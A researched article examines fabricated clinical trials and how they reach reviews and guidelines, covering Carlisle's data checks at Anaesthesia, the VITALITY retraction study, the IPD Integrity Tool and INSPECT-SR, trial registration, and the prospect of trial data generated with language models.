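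The 153 trials were not a random sample. Until March 2019 the journal asked for data only when something looked suspicious, which happened 16 times. It then began routinely asking for data from the seven countries that submitted the most trials (Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey). Leaving out the first 16 trials hardly changes the result: 35 of the remaining 137 were zombies, again 26 per cent. The choice of countries matters more, because Carlisle's breakdown by country implies that 34 of those 35 zombies were among the 108 trials from the seven countries and only one was among the 29 from elsewhere.

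Even that contrast is hard to interpret. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that the journal also requested data for every trial it had provisionally accepted, so many of the 29 had probably already passed peer review. Carlisle himself wondered whether he was quicker to suspect trials from some countries than others. He believes most journals would find much the same, but one journal's submissions cannot establish a rate for all of medicine. They do fit Wilkinson's view that fabricated trials were common before AI.

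There is stronger evidence that asking for data helps detect false data. When the journal made its requests routine, the share of all submissions in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4 to 29 per cent. A sudden decline in researchers' honesty is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

Carlisle still missed some. In one trial, he noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. The journal published another trial after five revisions and only then asked for its spreadsheet. Carlisle found copied segments when he sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on that file.

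Much of what he caught was copying, which people tend to do when they have thousands of cells to fill. A program that draws each value from a random-number generator doesn't need to copy, so the same checks might find fewer of the fakes made with a language model's help.

### From a fake trial to a treatment

A trial that one journal rejects can appear in another. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, including 15 "zombie" trials. *Anaesthesia* published only three of the 24. Its editors could not warn other journals beforehand because of confidentiality.

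A published trial can be included in a systematic review. Reviewers appraise each trial's methods, but the report of a fabricated trial can describe excellent methods. *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2024) states that reviewers typically did not assess whether trials were authentic.

For *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, known as the VITALITY study, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials. They found that 312 of these had been included in 4,095 meta-analyses, the pooled calculations inside systematic reviews. They could reproduce 3,902 of the calculations exactly, and repeated them without the retracted trials. The result gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0 per cent of cases, and in 8.4 per cent the effect changed direction,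 so that the other treatment came out ahead.

Meta-analyses of only a few trials changed most often, and corneal transplants for keratoconus have had few trials. Keane and colleagues found two randomised trials, with acuity results for 107 patients in total. If someone had published the surgeons' 300 invented patients as real, they would have made up almost three quarters of the combined total.

Retracting a trial does not reliably remove it from reviews. Of the 847 reviews that Xu and colleagues examined, 324 came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. Mo and colleagues cite a finding that only 5 per cent of affected reviews were later corrected.

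Guidelines are the last step before treatment. Xu and colleagues judged that retracted trials had substantially distorted 68 reviews, and they found 157 guideline documents that cited those reviews. But a guideline that cites a distorted review does not necessarily rely on the distorted result. One of their examples, a guideline on nausea after surgery, did not use the affected finding.

The fetal pillow, an inflatable device for difficult caesarean births, is a clearer case. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) report in *INSPECT-SR* that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed its recommendation on the device after a trial was retracted. They add that the trial appears to contain statistical anomalies, some of which any reader could have found in the abstract.

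The VITALITY figures include trials retracted for honest errors and leave out undetected fakes. They show how widely a bad trial can affect later reviews and guidelines, but not how many of the trials were fabricated.

### Two tools and what they can detect

Researchers have built two main tools to stop such trials earlier, one for people with the patient records and one for people with only the paper.

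The first is the IPD Integrity Tool, which Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues describe in *Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool*. It has 13 items that a reviewer can check from published information and 18 that require the participants' records. The 18 include checks for repeated patterns, missing correlations, impossible dates, odd sequences in how patients were assigned to treatments, and mismatches between the records and the paper. Reviewers rate each item as having no issues, minor issues or major issues, and a script does some of the calculations.

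Hunter and colleagues piloted the tool on 116 trials in the care of premature babies. They found at least one possible problem in 57 of the 73 trials with patient records. Most of these problems were minor or honest errors that the trial investigators cleared up, and Hunter and colleagues excluded only three of the 73 trials. They excluded nine of the 43 trials without records, a rate five times as high. Perhaps teams with unreliable trials are less willing to share data. Doubts are also harder to settle when nobody replies, and poor communication was among the reasons for exclusion.

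They then gave a reviewer 13 datasets, five with known problems and eight without, without saying which were which. The reviewer sorted all 13 correctly. Because the test was so small, the true detection rate could be as low as about 50 per cent, and the reviewer might wrongly fail up to about a third of sound datasets. The five bad datasets came from journal editors who had already caught them, so the test could not include fakes that editors miss.

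INSPECT-SR, the other tool, needs only the published trial and related public documents. Wilkinson led its development, and Wjst is one of the many co-authors. The tool has 21 checks: three on retractions and similar notices, five on how the researchers conducted and governed the trial, two on copied text or images, and 11 on the results. Reviewers judge whether they have no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, without adding up a score, and they should exclude trials that raise serious concerns. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that a serious concern is not an accusation of fraud. Forty people who tried a draft of the tool took a median of 45 minutes per trial.

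Most of the 11 checks on results look for contradictory or impossible numbers, such as an average that cannot exist or a wrongly calculated test. Like the GRIM test, they would not expose a well-made AI dataset whose averages a program had calculated correctly. A few checks assess whether the patients' characteristics, the dropouts or the treatment effect are plausible, and a fabricator who knows the field would be more likely to pass these. Mo and colleagues list statistically plausible fabrication among the things that INSPECT-SR does not catch on its own.

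A reviewer using the IPD Integrity Tool should have caught the surgeons' 2023 file, because the tool checks for missing correlations and odd dates. The four refined datasets that later passed as authentic would be harder to catch, and nobody seems to have tested the tool on them. Wilkinson and colleagues say it is unclear how well language models could help someone get around the checks in INSPECT-SR. They accept that publishing the checks might help some fabricators avoid detection, but expect it to expose and deter many more, because most have so far assumed that nobody would look.

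Whether reviewers use INSPECT-SR depends partly on Cochrane, an international organisation whose systematic reviews inform many guidelines. Mo and colleagues say that Cochrane endorsed the tool in October 2025. Cochrane's launch notice, *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*, says only that the developers had submitted it for formal endorsement and that more details were expected before the end of the year. *Welcome to the Author Digest, October 2025* (2025), also from Cochrane, lists it as "an optional tool", and a Cochrane page on retractions encourages authors to apply it or something similar when they update a review. Mo and colleagues are therefore the only source for the date of a formal endorsement, and Cochrane's own wording recommends the tool without requiring it.

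When reviewers screen trials, their conclusions can change. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a project that applied an earlier Cochrane screening tool to 374 trials in 18 reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. A quarter of the trials merited exclusion, and the results of 14 reviews changed. A trial can fail such a screen without being fabricated, so these figures are better evidence of how much reviews depend on doubtful trials than of fraud.

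### Evidence outside the spreadsheet

Five of INSPECT-SR's checks cover a trial's conduct and governance, so they do not depend on how realistic the invented numbers are. They ask reviewers to consider whether the trial had ethics approval, whether and when it was registered, whether the registry entry matches the paper, and whether the team could plausibly have recruited those patients and done the work with its resources. For example, a reviewer could ask whether a hospital does enough corneal transplants to have enrolled 300 patients with keratoconus.

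Wjst similarly noted that investigators would find no registry entry for the surgeons' trial. But a fabricator can register a trial that never takes place. Bramley and colleagues provide some evidence, from 209 of the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, that registration does not help identify untrustworthy ones. Of the 35 that Carlisle had judged untrustworthy, 33 (94 per cent) were registered, compared with 93 per cent of the rest.

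Registration looks more useful in the VITALITY data, where 81 per cent of the retracted trials were unregistered. Many of these were old, but 74 per cent of the retracted trials from 2011 onwards were also unregistered. The *Anaesthesia* sample left out papers that editors had rejected without review, which may have included unregistered trials. A missing entry is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but registration alone offers little reassurance. It does remove some of the speed that worried Giannaccare, because reviewers can compare the date of the entry with the start of recruitment.

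Ethics approval has the same weakness, because it shows that somebody planned a study but not that the study happened. It can also be hard to confirm. Carlisle writes that the journal's editors spent "many frustrating fruitless hours" trying to reach ethics committees and regulators in other countries.

Hospital records and signed consent forms are much stronger evidence, since they come from the patients' treatment. Both operations in the surgeons' trial use donor tissue, so 300 real patients would have needed at least 300 donor corneas, and the eye banks that supplied them should have records. In the Dutch stroke case, investigators settled the matter with blood samples and interviews. But a journal cannot inspect a hospital's files, so it has to ask the authors' employer to investigate. *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty getting universities and hospitals to do this. One had still not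 finished more than a year after the journal's request.

Many medical studies are not trials and do not normally need to be registered. The Surgisphere papers were supposedly based on existing hospital records, and on two of them only one author had access to the data. INSPECT-SR does not yet cover such studies, though its developers plan a version that will. For now, an invented hospital database faces fewer outside checks than an invented trial.

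### What journals ask for

Journals could ask for the individual rows of data. Bramley and colleagues report that *The BMJ* changed its policy in 2024 and now requires all research authors to place their data and statistical code in a public repository. Xu and colleagues name *PLOS Medicine* as another journal with strict rules on registration and data sharing, but say that many journals still lack them. Few authors share their data without such a rule. Only six of the 209 manuscripts in Bramley and colleagues' sample offered open data, and another 28 offered data on request.

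Authors are more likely to share their data when an editor asks before deciding on their paper. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, studied 68 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between June 2023 and February 2024, and 59 of the teams (87 per cent) supplied patient records. After the request, six teams reported errors in their own manuscripts before anyone had pointed out a problem. One team withdrew its paper without sending any data, for reasons that may or may not have been innocent.

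Bramley recorded whether the files would allow someone to reproduce the results, but lacked the resources to try. Now that a fabricator can quickly produce records to order, requiring authors to submit data offers much less protection than it did before 2023 unless someone also examines it. Carlisle thought most journals could examine it, perhaps by employing a part-time analyst.

### Confirmed cases

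There is no well-known case of a published medical study whose dataset turned out to be generated by a language model. In July 2026, Mo and colleagues warned of synthetic trials without the usual warning signs but gave no actual example.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no trial with AI-generated data has been published. The retracted trials in the VITALITY study had been in print for a median of 21 months before retraction. At that pace, a fake trial published in mid-2024 would have stayed in print until the spring of 2026, and many fakes are never retracted. Detecting a fake usually requires patient records that most journals do not hold.

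Even a retraction might not reveal how the authors made the data. Rows from a random-number generator look the same whether a person or a language model wrote the program, and a journal can retract a paper for unreliable data without finding out where the data came from. *Anaesthesia*'s editors learned about the medical student only because the authors told them.
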